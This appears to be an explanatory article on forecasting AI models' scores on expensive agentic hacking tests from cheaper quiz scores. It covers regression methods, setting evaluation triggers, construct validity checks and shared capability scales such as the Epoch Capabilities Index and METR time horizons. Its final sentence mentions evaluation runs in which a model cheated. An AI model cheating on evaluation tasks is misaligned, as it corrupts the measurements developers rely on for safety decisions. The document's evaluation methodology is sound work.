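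Choosing which models to leave out by their quiz scores is safer. If many models that score below 30% on the quiz solve no tasks, the tester can leave out every model below 30%, including those that solved a task or two.

Another option is to keep the zeros and fit the curve to the counts of passed and failed tasks. A result of 0 out of 50 then counts as evidence about how low the curve is at that point. That result would happen 36% of the time if the true rate were 2%, but almost never if it were 20%. The binomial formula accounts only for chance, so this method needs an extra term for real differences between models. Without it, the error range would be too narrow.

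When models score near the ceiling, a few questions can have too much influence on the fitted curve. The difference between 97% and 99% on a 200-question quiz is four questions, and a few errors in the answer key could account for it. On the logit scale, that difference is about as large as the one between 50% and 75%. A tester should drop models with scores this high or give them less weight, and should then avoid using the curve to forecast for a new model that scores 98%.

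### Three ways to fit the curve

The simplest method is to convert both scores to logits, which often makes the relation roughly straight, and fit an ordinary regression line:

logit B = a + b × logit A

A is the quiz score and B is the agentic score. Ordinary regression finds the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

This treats the quiz scores as exact. Noise in the agentic scores scatters the points up and down but doesn't change the slope on average. Noise in the quiz scores makes the slope too flat. The model with the highest quiz score probably had some good luck, so its point lies too far to the right, and the lowest probably had some bad luck, so its point lies too far to the left. The points are therefore spread out more widely from side to side than they should be. On average, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied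 by

1 − (variance of the noise in A)/(variance of the observed scores on A)

Binomial noise flattens the slope more when the quiz is shorter or the models' scores span a narrower range. For eight models that score from 20% to 90%, the noise flattens the slope by only about 2% on a 200-question quiz and by 10% on a 40-question quiz. With 40 questions and only four models, scoring from 50% to 80%, it flattens the slope by about a third.

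Deming regression, a form of errors-in-variables regression, allows for noise in both scores. The tester has to supply δ, the variance of the noise in B divided by the variance of the noise in A. With Sxx and Syy as the sums of squared distances from the average on each axis, and Sxy as the matching sum of products, the slope is

b = (D + √(D² + 4δSxy²))/(2Sxy), where D = Syy − δSxx

Clinical laboratories use this method to compare two instruments that measure the same samples. The paper *Is the Bland-Altman plot method useful without inferences* cites a study by Linnet in which Deming regression performed better than ordinary regression. Laboratories usually have far more data, though. According to *Sample size, power and effect size revisited*, one guideline recommends at least 100 samples when a manufacturer validates an instrument.

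Repeated runs can provide an estimate of δ, but they miss the scatter that arises because some models really are better at acting than their quiz scores imply. This scatter belongs with the noise in B. If a tester counts only run-to-run noise, δ will be too small and the slope too steep.

The flattened line is often the right one for forecasting. If the new model resembles the old ones and takes the same quiz once, its high score is partly luck too, and the flatter slope accounts for that. The correction matters when the new score is more precise than the old ones, for instance because it averages ten runs, or when the developer has other reasons to think the model is stronger than any in the sample, which make its high score less likely to be luck. The flattened line would underestimate such a model, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

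Equipercentile matching, the method behind the ACT–SAT concordance, pairs scores that have the same percentile rank. The resulting curve can take any rising shape, so the tester doesn't have to choose one in advance, but does have to estimate every percentile from the data.

*The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) compared 69 methods on data from 1,000 real exams, with samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates per test. Different groups took the two tests, which shared some items. Equating is harder with this design than when everyone takes both tests. At least one other method consistently beat equipercentile matching with unsmoothed percentiles. With 100 candidates or fewer, the best methods included one based on the Rasch model, which represents each candidate's skill as a single number and so assumes much more than equipercentile matching about how the scores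 are related. Few AI studies have even 50 models, so assuming a straight line is usually the better choice. Equipercentile matching also can't predict the score of a model that scores higher than all the others.

If repeating the agentic test is too expensive, the tester can still account for the uncertainty in each score when fitting the curve. Song and colleagues randomly resampled the benchmark's tasks to create many alternative versions of each model's agentic score, then fitted the prediction to all of them. This reduced the average prediction error from 4.6 to 3.8 points.

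### An invented example with eight models

Suppose eight unrelated models take quiz A and agentic test B, with the scores in the first two columns below. All the numbers are invented. Ordinary regression on the logits gives

logit B = −1.88 + 1.31 × logit A

| Score on A | Score on B | Fitted score on B | Residual, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 2.4% | −0.19 |
| 30% | 5% | 4.8% | +0.05 |
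| 40% | 8% | 8.2% | −0.03 |
| 50% | 15% | 13.3% | +0.14 |
| 60% | 22% | 20.7% | +0.08 |
| 70% | 35% | 31.8% | +0.14 |
| 80% | 48% | 48.6% | −0.02 |
| 90% | 70% | 73.3% | −0.16 |

The squared residuals add up to 0.115. Dividing by 6 (eight models minus two for the line's slope and intercept) and taking the square root gives a residual spread, s, of 0.14. Deming regression with δ = 1 only changes the slope from 1.31 to 1.32, because points this close to a line can contain little noise.

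The residuals are negative at both ends and mostly positive in the middle, so the true relation may be slightly curved. Adding a squared term to the equation halves the residual spread, to 0.07. The forecast for a model that scores 75% on A rises only from 39% to 41%, but the forecast for a model that scores 95%, which is beyond the last data point, falls from 88% to 82%. Eight points are too few to choose confidently between a line and a curve, so the rest of the example uses the line.

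A new model scores 75% on A, a logit of 1.10. The line predicts a logit of −0.43 on B, or 39%. This forecast has two sources of error. The line itself is uncertain, because a different eight models would have given a slightly different one. The new model will also miss the line, just as the other eight did. With x as the new model's logit on A, and x̄ as the average logit of the eight models, the standard errors are

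error of the line = s × √(1/8 + (x − x̄)²/Sxx) = 0.06

error for a new model = s × √(1 + 1/8 + (x − x̄)²/Sxx) = 0.15

A 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors in each direction. The multiplier would be 1.96 with unlimited data, but it is larger here because the tester has to estimate the spread from only eight models. At a quiz score of 75%, the interval for the fitted line is 36% to 43%, and the interval for a new model, called the prediction interval, is 31% to 48%. A developer deciding about one model needs the prediction interval. Plots often shade only the interval for the line, which makes the forecast look about twice as precise as it is.

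### Setting the trigger

Suppose the developer has to run test B on any model that might reach 20% on it. The fitted line reaches 20% on B at a score of 59% on test A. A score of 59% would be a poor trigger for running B, because about half the models that score 59% on A would already have passed 20% on B.

A safer trigger is a quiz score of 52%, where the upper end of the prediction interval reaches 20%. A new model with that score is forecast to get only about 15%, and it has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of scoring above 20% if it behaves like the other eight.

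The trigger depends heavily on the spread, and a spread of 0.14 is optimistic. If B had 100 tasks and the weakest model tried each once, luck alone could shift its logit by as much as 0.7. If every residual were twice as large, the line would stay the same but the safer trigger would fall to 46%:

| | Spread of 0.14 | Spread of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on B for a model at 75% on A | 39% | 39% |
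| 95% prediction interval | 31% to 48% | 24% to 58% |
| Trigger on A from the line | 59% | 59% |
| Trigger on A from the upper bound | 52% | 46% |

With the doubled spread, the developer would have to start running B once a model's forecast reached only 11%. Adding more models wouldn't help much if they scattered as widely as the first eight. At the original spread of 0.14, even an unlimited number would raise the trigger only from 52% to 54%.

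## Testing whether the relation is stable and specific to the capability

The 52% trigger is safe only if the next model behaves like the eight used to draw the curve. The relation between quiz and attack scores may differ for another developer's models, or for next year's. The two tests may also agree only because newer models do better at almost everything. A tester has to check for these problems separately, because a relation can be very stable without being specific to hacking.

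### Forecasting models left out of the fit

The basic check is to leave some models out, fit the curve to the rest, and compare its forecasts with the left-out models' actual scores. The result depends on which models the tester leaves out. Leaving out one at a time is the easiest test, because close relatives of the missing model usually stay in the fit. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once shows how well the curve predicts scores for a developer it wasn't fitted to. Leaving out every model released after a certain date is closest to forecasting the next model's score.

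Suppose the eight invented models came out in order of their quiz scores. The forecasts for the three latest would be:

| Score on quiz A | Real score on test B | Forecast with only that model left out | Forecast with all three left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 31% | 36% |
| 80% | 48% | 49% | 56% |
| 90% | 70% | 76% | 80% |

With all three left out, the forecasts for the two strongest models are 8 and 10 points too high. You couldn't detect this from the fit to the first five models, which lie even closer to their line (a spread of 0.09 logits) than all eight do to theirs. The prediction interval widens beyond the data. For the strongest model it runs from 69% to 88%, which just includes the actual score of 70%.

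With more models, a tester can repeat the exercise over time by fitting the curve to all models released by the end of one year, forecasting the scores of those released in the next six months, then adding them to the fit and continuing. The tester has to choose the transformation and the rule for dropping weak models before looking at the later scores, because trying six curves and keeping the one that best forecasts the newest models in effect fits the curve to those models.

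*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which looks for a few benchmarks whose scores predict the rest, uses two of these designs. It randomly divides the models into ten groups, predicts each group's scores using the other nine, and repeats this for five different divisions. It also checks whether the chosen benchmarks still predict the rest for models released after the selection. Random division alone can make a method look more accurate than it is, because models from every period end up in both the fitting and the test data.

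### Whether one curve serves every group

School testers call a link population invariant if the same curve serves every group of test-takers, which the ACT–SAT concordance did not quite do for women and men. For AI models, the groups might be developers, release years, or models that reason at length before answering and models that don't. A tester can check by adding two terms to the regression:

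logit B = a + b × logit A + c × group + d × group × logit A

The variable "group" is 1 for models in the group and 0 for all others. The coefficient c is the gap between the two lines at a quiz score of 50%, and d is the difference in their slopes. If both coefficients are close to zero, one curve is enough for both sets of models.

Even a modest gap matters at the trigger. Suppose one company's models follow a line 0.5 logits above everyone else's. At a quiz score of 52%, the forecast for its next model would be 22% instead of 15%, which is above the 20% level the trigger is meant to detect. The correlation between the tests could be the same in both groups, so comparing correlations would not reveal the gap.

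*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, compares its scores with those on Arena-Hard, where OpenAI's GPT-4 judges the answers. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.88, but two versions of GPT-4 did much better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench, probably because the judge favoured its own style. A curve fitted to other companies' models would have predicted Arena-Hard scores that were too low for these two.

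*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides a less obvious case. It looks for the few dimensions that account for most of the differences between models' scores. It finds a large dimension of general capability and a second dimension, of borderline significance, which it describes as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. It calls the second "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. If the pattern is real, a curve that converts scores on a mathematics quiz to scores on an agentic test would underestimate Claude's agentic score, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

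Resampling by family shows how much any of these results depends on a few groups of related models. The tester draws families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, includes every model in each drawn family, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the error range. This range depends on how families are defined. In one large benchmark study described below, the 53 models belong to 31 families but come from only 15 developers, and four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models count as four families. If consecutive generations share quirks, counting them as separate families makes the error range too narrow.

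### How release dates change a correlation

Reports on paired evaluations usually give a correlation and not a test on held-out models. A correlation depends heavily on how many years of models it covers. Suppose that, within any one year, scores on two tests have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of r, and that the average on both rises by 10 points a year. Over several years the correlation is

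(variance between years + r × variance within a year)/(variance between years + variance within a year)

The variance within a year is 100. If each year has the same number of models, the variance between years is 0 when the releases span one year, 67 when they span three and 292 when they span six.

| Years of releases | Correlation if r = 0.3 | Correlation if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
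| 3 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

In the last column, the two tests are related only in that scores on both improve over time, yet their correlation across six years of models is 0.74. For a developer choosing between this year's models, scores on one test would not help predict scores on the other.

Conversely, a narrow range of models can hide a real relation, because the differences between them are small compared with the noise. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that, within a narrow band of ability, one benchmark's raw scores have a rank correlation (the correlation between the models' positions in two rankings) of only 0.21 with estimated capability. The remedy in both cases is to report the range of dates and scores along with the correlation, and to repeat the calculation for models released within, say, a year of each other.

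Epoch AI has published rank correlations between the benchmarks in its public database, which covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI's description of the analysis reverses the last two figures, but according to its summary, agreement across categories is nearly as high as within them, which fits only if 0.79 is the figure within categories. The number of benchmarks is unclear, because the summary gives 17 and the description gives 15.

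Some of the agreement between two benchmarks arises because newer models tend to score higher on both. Scores for the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two models the same way. Fiction.liveBench, by contrast, covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* attributes the high correlations of the time horizon and FrontierMath partly to this effect, although current models do differ on both benchmarks.

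Some pairs of benchmarks also share very few models, since Epoch AI required only five per pair. Two random rankings of five models would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. *The Price of Intelligence* does not count a pair with fewer than 20 shared models as evidence either way. The only negative correlation it found, between GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and a newer mathematics benchmark, is based on eleven models.

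Even at face value, the gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is small, so knowing that two benchmarks both test coding, for example, only slightly raises the agreement one should expect between them. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found higher agreement between two benchmarks of different capabilities than between some benchmarks of the same capability. It measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. IFEval, a test of following instructions, and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, had a τ of 0.80, so they ordered about 90% of pairs the same way. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a lower τ with the other mathematics benchmarks (0.62 to 0.71).

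### Comparing capabilities and methods together

If benchmarks on unrelated subjects agree this well, a correlation between two hacking tests is weak evidence that either measures hacking. It has to be compared with other correlations. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) expresses the underlying idea for language models by treating an observed result as the sum of the trait, the effect of the method and random error. Its framework excludes code and formal logic, so it is little use for hacking, but Campbell and Fiske's table has no such restriction.

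The smallest version has two capabilities and two methods. Suppose forty models take a quiz and an agentic test on hacking, and a quiz and an agentic test on biology, with these invented correlations:

| | Hacking quiz | Biology quiz | Hacking agent test | Biology agent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking quiz | (0.95) | | | |
| Biology quiz | 0.85 | (0.94) | | |
| Hacking agent test | 0.70 | 0.66 | (0.90) | |
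| Biology agent test | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 | (0.89) |

Each number in brackets is a reliability, the correlation of a test with a repeat of itself. These are the highest numbers in the table, as they should be. Two tests of the same capability that use different methods correlate at 0.70 for hacking and 0.68 for biology. On its own, the 0.70 looks like decent evidence that the hacking quiz predicts hacking.

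The biology quiz predicts the hacking agent test almost as well (0.66) as the hacking quiz does (0.70), so most of the 0.70 is not specific to hacking. The two quizzes correlate at 0.85 and the two agent tests at 0.80, so tests that share a method correlate more strongly than tests that share a capability. Campbell and Fiske's rules, as listed in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, require the 0.70 to exceed all three of the other correlations. The same 0.70 would have been strong evidence of a relation specific to hacking if the two quizzes had correlated at 0.4, and the biology quiz and the hacking agent test at 0.3.

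### Holding general capability fixed

A more direct test is whether the quiz still predicts the attack among models of equal general capability. The tester needs a measure of general capability, G, such as the average score on a range of benchmarks in other subjects. The partial correlation between A and B with G held fixed is

(r_AB − r_AG × r_BG)/√((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

Suppose the quiz and the attack correlate at 0.80, the quiz and G at 0.90, and the attack and G at 0.85. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765, between the quiz and the attack. The partial correlation controlling for G is 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with forty models. If each test correlated with G at only 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.61.

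To check whether the quiz improves forecasts, the tester can predict test B scores from G alone, then from G and the quiz together, and compare the errors on held-out models. If adding the quiz doesn't reduce the errors, it can still work as a screen, but so can the general benchmarks the developer already runs. Neither would help much with a model whose hacking skill doesn't match its general capability, for instance because the developer trained it on attack logs, and that is probably the model a developer would most want a warning about.

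Holding G fixed removes part of the hacking skill being studied if G includes hacking tests, and it leaves in some of the effect of general capability if G is noisy. For example, suppose the quiz and the attack each correlate at 0.90 with true general capability and share nothing else. Their partial correlation is zero when true general capability is held fixed, but 0.46 when the tester instead uses a measured G with a reliability of 0.80. The tester could easily mistake that 0.46 for a specific link between the two hacking tests.

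G also depends on the models and benchmarks used to derive it. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that separate studies have found one, two and three factors behind language models' scores. It attributes this to changes in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little. According to Sakhawat and colleagues, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) shows that simple factor models tend to act as proxies for model size. If a tester uses one as G, models with equal G may therefore be equal in size but differ in general capability.

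*Safetywashing* (2024) applied this kind of check to safety benchmarks and found that about half correlated strongly with a general capability score. Measures of weaponisation risk had a significant negative correlation with it. The sign of the correlation for a test of hazardous knowledge depends on whether correct answers raise or lower the score, so a tester should look at the size of the correlation as well as its direction.

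### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks test four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 test seven safety properties, such as refusing harmful requests and avoiding bias. They gave the same label to benchmarks that claim to measure roughly the same thing, then compared the models' rankings between benchmarks with the same label and between benchmarks with different labels.

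They analysed 48 of the 56 tests. They excluded four because the best model barely beat the median model, and another four because the scores mostly reflected whether models followed the answer format. One test in this second group requires single-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 questions need a route with two steps, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

The average rank correlation between two capability benchmarks was the same, to two decimal places, whether they had the same label or different ones. This excludes summarisation, which was the exception. So a reasoning benchmark predicts performance on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicts performance on another reasoning benchmark.

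Desai and colleagues also checked this with individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one model with a single skill for both and another with a separate skill for each. They then compared how well the two models predicted answers left out of the fit, using AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Separate skills raised AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by slightly more, 0.016, for two reasoning benchmarks.

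Total scores on two benchmarks can rise together even when different skills decide the individual answers. Total scores on CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, correlated at 0.57, but assuming separate skills for the two raised AUC by 0.063, more than five times the average increase for capability benchmarks with the same label.

Safety labels were far less consistent. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability, and many pairs of refusal, bias and safety-detection benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Some benchmarks seem to have the wrong label. For example, BBQ, a common test of social bias, includes questions like "Maria and John both go to the gym. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor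 reasoning. The models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

The most important result for converting scores is that sharing a score format predicts agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than sharing a concept does. Desai and colleagues tested this on every pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and found a coefficient of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they divided formats only into model-graded and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept disappeared.

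That second comparison is hard to interpret because every model-graded benchmark left in the analysis tests refusal or over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Format and subject therefore overlap almost completely, and a regression can't separate their effects well. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark provides better evidence that format matters, because a grouping by similarity placed it with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-response refusal tests. Much of a quiz's correlation with other quizzes may come from their shared format, which a network attack doesn't have.

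Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement between two tests may reflect the concept rather than bad measurement. Benchmark developers often describe a concept so loosely that two tests of it can disagree and both be valid. A concept may also have several parts that need not correlate, like the five signs added up in the Apgar score for newborn babies. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the general capability factor, which could account for much of the agreement between capability labels, and they suggest that future work subtract it first.

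They also excluded all multi-turn tasks to save compute, so none of the 56 benchmarks is agentic. The data therefore don't cover the move from quizzes to agentic tasks, where method effects may well be largest.

The main findings seem stable over time. Desai and colleagues tested nine key results separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, and eight held in both halves. The ninth kept its sign but lost statistical significance. This is close to a test of population invariance, but it compares averages of correlations, so the curve relating two particular benchmarks could still have changed.

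### When tests of one dangerous capability disagree

Developers test models for persuasion before release, but different persuasion tests can rank the same models very differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models. The tasks ranged from improving a persuasive text to posing as a con artist and talking another model into a donation. Across the eight tests with reliable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

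Noise can produce low correlations. A standard correction divides the correlation by √(r_A × r_B), where r_A and r_B are the reliabilities of the two tests, to estimate what it would be with perfect measurement. With reliabilities of 0.80, the lowest that Dementaviciute and colleagues accepted for these eight, the correction raises a correlation of 0.25 only to 0.31, which is below 0.7, a common standard for two measures of the same thing.

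Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, and models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement by about a quarter. Scoring refusals as zero measures the model as its users encounter it. A developer worried about someone removing the safeguards needs scores that leave refusals out, which measure the model when it is willing to help. The same choice affects quizzes on weapons, such as WMDP, which covers biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers on WMDP, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of its 1,000 questions, so the model's score is almost useless as a measure of how much it knows.

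Scores on most of the tests of honest argument tracked general capability, but scores on two of the three manipulation tests did not. The analysis included only eight tests, so Dementaviciute and colleagues call this pattern indicative. It suggests that a developer couldn't predict how well a model manipulates people from how well it writes arguments, and that a curve fitted for one type of persuasion shouldn't be labeled as a curve for persuasion in general.

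### What the items cover and which relations to expect

Correlations can show that two tests disagree, but finding out why usually means reading the questions. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this. A user describes a skill in ordinary words, and the tool returns matching items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A model acting as judge rated 87% of the returned items relevant for writing a function in Python, but only 10% for the same task in Go, another programming language. A "coding" score built from such items mostly measures skill in Python. A hacking quiz could be just as uneven, with many questions on websites and hardly any on moving from one machine to the next.

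Diddee and colleagues then ranked eight models twice on each skill, once using an established benchmark and once using items that the tool had found elsewhere and people had judged at least partly relevant. To allow for the smaller number of items, they compared the agreement between the two rankings with what a random sample of equal size from the original benchmark would give. The rankings held for some skills and nearly reversed for others. The top models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near the bottom when they had to complete passages on the same subject.

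They found three recurring causes when they read the items. The two tests could be marked on different things. They could use the same word for different skills, such as "puzzles", which meant counting coloured objects in one benchmark and helping a beginner with a crossword in another. Or one test could require a definition and the other its use in context, which is also a large part of the difference between a security quiz and a network attack. With only eight models, some of the reversals may be due to chance, but the causes are plausible and easy to look for.

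A tester who searches long enough can find an explanation for any pattern of correlations. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, therefore argues that researchers should write down the relations they expect before they design the tests. These expectations form a nomological network, which lists the tasks that make up a capability and states how the capability should relate to others. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.

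For hacking, a tester might predict that quiz scores will correlate strongly with scores on the network attack, less strongly with general programming and weakly with an agentic biology test. The last prediction would almost certainly fail for raw scores, because most benchmarks correlate closely with each other. Freiesleben's approach can allow for this because it starts from a theory of human abilities that includes a general factor, which makes all abilities correlate. The tester would then predict the correlations that remain when general capability is held fixed, and could reasonably expect the one with biology to be near zero.

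If the data contradict the map, either a test or the map may be wrong, and there is no rule for deciding which. Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark first, since methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. The map comes from human psychology, and language models may be organised differently. He accepts that the map may need revising, but argues that people will read words like "reasoning" in their human sense anyway, so the tests should start from that sense.

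The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that no correlation, however strong, is enough, because a valid test requires a real attribute that causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that nobody can yet show such an attribute inside a language model for anything as complex as reasoning, and that if one exists, it should produce the expected correlations. A developer who only wants a forecast doesn't need to settle this dispute. But Freiesleben also asks that a score used as a stand-in for real-world ability correlate with the real outcome. For hacking, that outcome would be a successful attack on a real organisation, which no tester can arrange, so even the expensive simulated network is a stand-in.

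## Translating through a shared capability scale

Fitting a separate curve for every pair of tests becomes impractical as the number of tests grows. Ten tests make 45 pairs and 38 make 703, and for many pairs, too few models have taken both tests to fit a curve. The alternative is to place all models and tests on a single capability scale. A model's quiz score then gives its position on the scale, which is used to calculate its expected score on the network attack.

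In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built such a scale from the results in Epoch AI's benchmark database. They chose the simplest version they could, with one number for each model's capability, to see whether it would work at all.

### One equation for every benchmark

The whole method rests on one equation:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the inverse of the logit, so σ(0) is 50%, σ(1) is 73% and σ(2) is 88%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's items are more similar in difficulty.

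This is essentially the earlier one-skill formula, with the logit in place of the probit and the slope α in place of 1/s. Writing it for two benchmarks and eliminating the capability, as before, gives

logit score₂ = (α₂/α₁) × logit score₁ + α₂(D₁ − D₂)

Under the shared scale, the logit scores of any two benchmarks are related by a straight line. For example, suppose a quiz has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1.5, and a simulated attack has a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2. The line is logit attack = 2 × logit quiz − 2. A model that scores 73% on the quiz has a logit of 1, which corresponds to a capability of 2. Its forecast score on the attack is therefore 50%.

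Fitting all 703 lines separately would take 1,406 numbers, two for each line. With the shared scale, every line can be calculated from 76 numbers, a slope and a difficulty for each of the 38 benchmarks.

### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models. A full table, with a score for every model on every benchmark, would have 6,802, so about four fifths of it is empty. They dropped any model with three or fewer scores, since it would do little to connect the benchmarks. They then used an ordinary least-squares routine to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the known scores, with a small penalty on large values. The fit takes a few seconds.

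The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the equation uses only the difference between them. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. This choice affects what a capability of 2.65 means, but not translation between benchmarks, because the line relating two benchmarks keeps the same slope and intercept under either change. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the results very little.

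Ho and colleagues tested the fit with ten-fold cross-validation and reported an R² of 0.86 and a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. They must have held out individual scores rather than whole models, because a model with no scores has no capability estimate. The test is therefore easier than forecasting scores for a new model that has only a quiz score. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% did just as well as the S-shaped curve, so the good fit isn't evidence for the curve's exact shape.

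The fit is weakest on the newest and hardest benchmarks, where developers most need it. Nearly all the scores on these benchmarks are low, so the position of the curve's steep part is uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. If so, its forecasts for stronger models will be too low, and a developer watching for a dangerous level of skill would be warned too late.

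They also used average scores rather than answers to individual questions, which many benchmark makers don't publish. As a result, a benchmark's influence on the scale depends on how its makers divided up its questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

### Linking tests that share few models

The main advantage of the shared scale is that it can link two tests even if no model has taken both. Suppose twenty models have taken the hacking quiz and a mathematics benchmark, and twenty others have taken the mathematics benchmark and the simulated attack. A curve from quiz to attack can't be fitted directly, but the mathematics scores place both tests on the scale. The same kind of chain connects tests from different periods. Scores on WinoGrande and FrontierMath can't be usefully compared directly, because today's strongest models would all score near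 100% on WinoGrande, and the models that found it hard would score zero on FrontierMath.

This method assumes that the tests in the middle of the chain measure the same thing as the tests at its ends. Suppose the second group of twenty all came from a developer whose models are better at acting than at mathematics. Their attack scores would be high for their mathematics scores, so the fit would underestimate the attack's difficulty. Every forecast from quiz to attack would then be too high for other developers' models, and there would be no models with scores on both tests to reveal the error.

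### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same method to data that it keeps updating and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each benchmark, it also plots a curve of the expected score at every index value, along with the actual scores used to fit it. A reader can translate a score by hand by finding the matching index value on one benchmark's curve, then reading the expected score at that value on another's.

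Epoch AI fits all the data together, so adding a model or benchmark can slightly change the values of models whose own scores haven't changed. A published translation should give the date of the index it uses. Each value is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 has an index of 142.7 with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7, and o3 has 147.1 with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5.

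The index has a more basic limitation for dangerous capabilities because, according to Epoch AI, a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its field. A model trained mainly to attack networks would be an example. Epoch AI partly addresses this with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, on the same scale as the general index. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 has the mathematics scores expected of a model with a general index of 160. The five-point gap works like a residual for a whole subject, but is steadier than a residual on a single test because it combines at least two benchmarks.

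### From capability to time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. Measuring it is slow and expensive, so it is a natural target for translation. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability estimate and a horizon from METR, picked about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. They kept the other 40% for validation. The result was

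time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Twenty of the 38 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few for a fit, and the median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning that its forecasts were worse than guessing the average each time. That is surprising, because METR's tasks are also mostly about software.

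Six benchmarks scored higher than the shared scale's 0.85, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each of those six scores was based on at most 13 models. The shared scale's score was based on about twice that many, so its validation set probably contained only about ten models.

Ho and colleagues state no unit for the horizon, but their own forecasts make sense only in minutes. The formula can be compared with the table that METR published in January 2026:

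| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | Horizon in METR's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The GPT-5 estimate looks good, but it is a weak test of the formula. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and any capability between 2.53 and 2.91 would have given a horizon inside it. That capability range covers about eight months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues also don't say whether GPT-5 was in the 60% used for the fit, so the formula may have been fitted partly to the result it predicts here. The formula comes from METR's original horizons, while the January table uses a revised set of tasks. A horizon also depends on whether the tester counts runs in which the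 model cheated.

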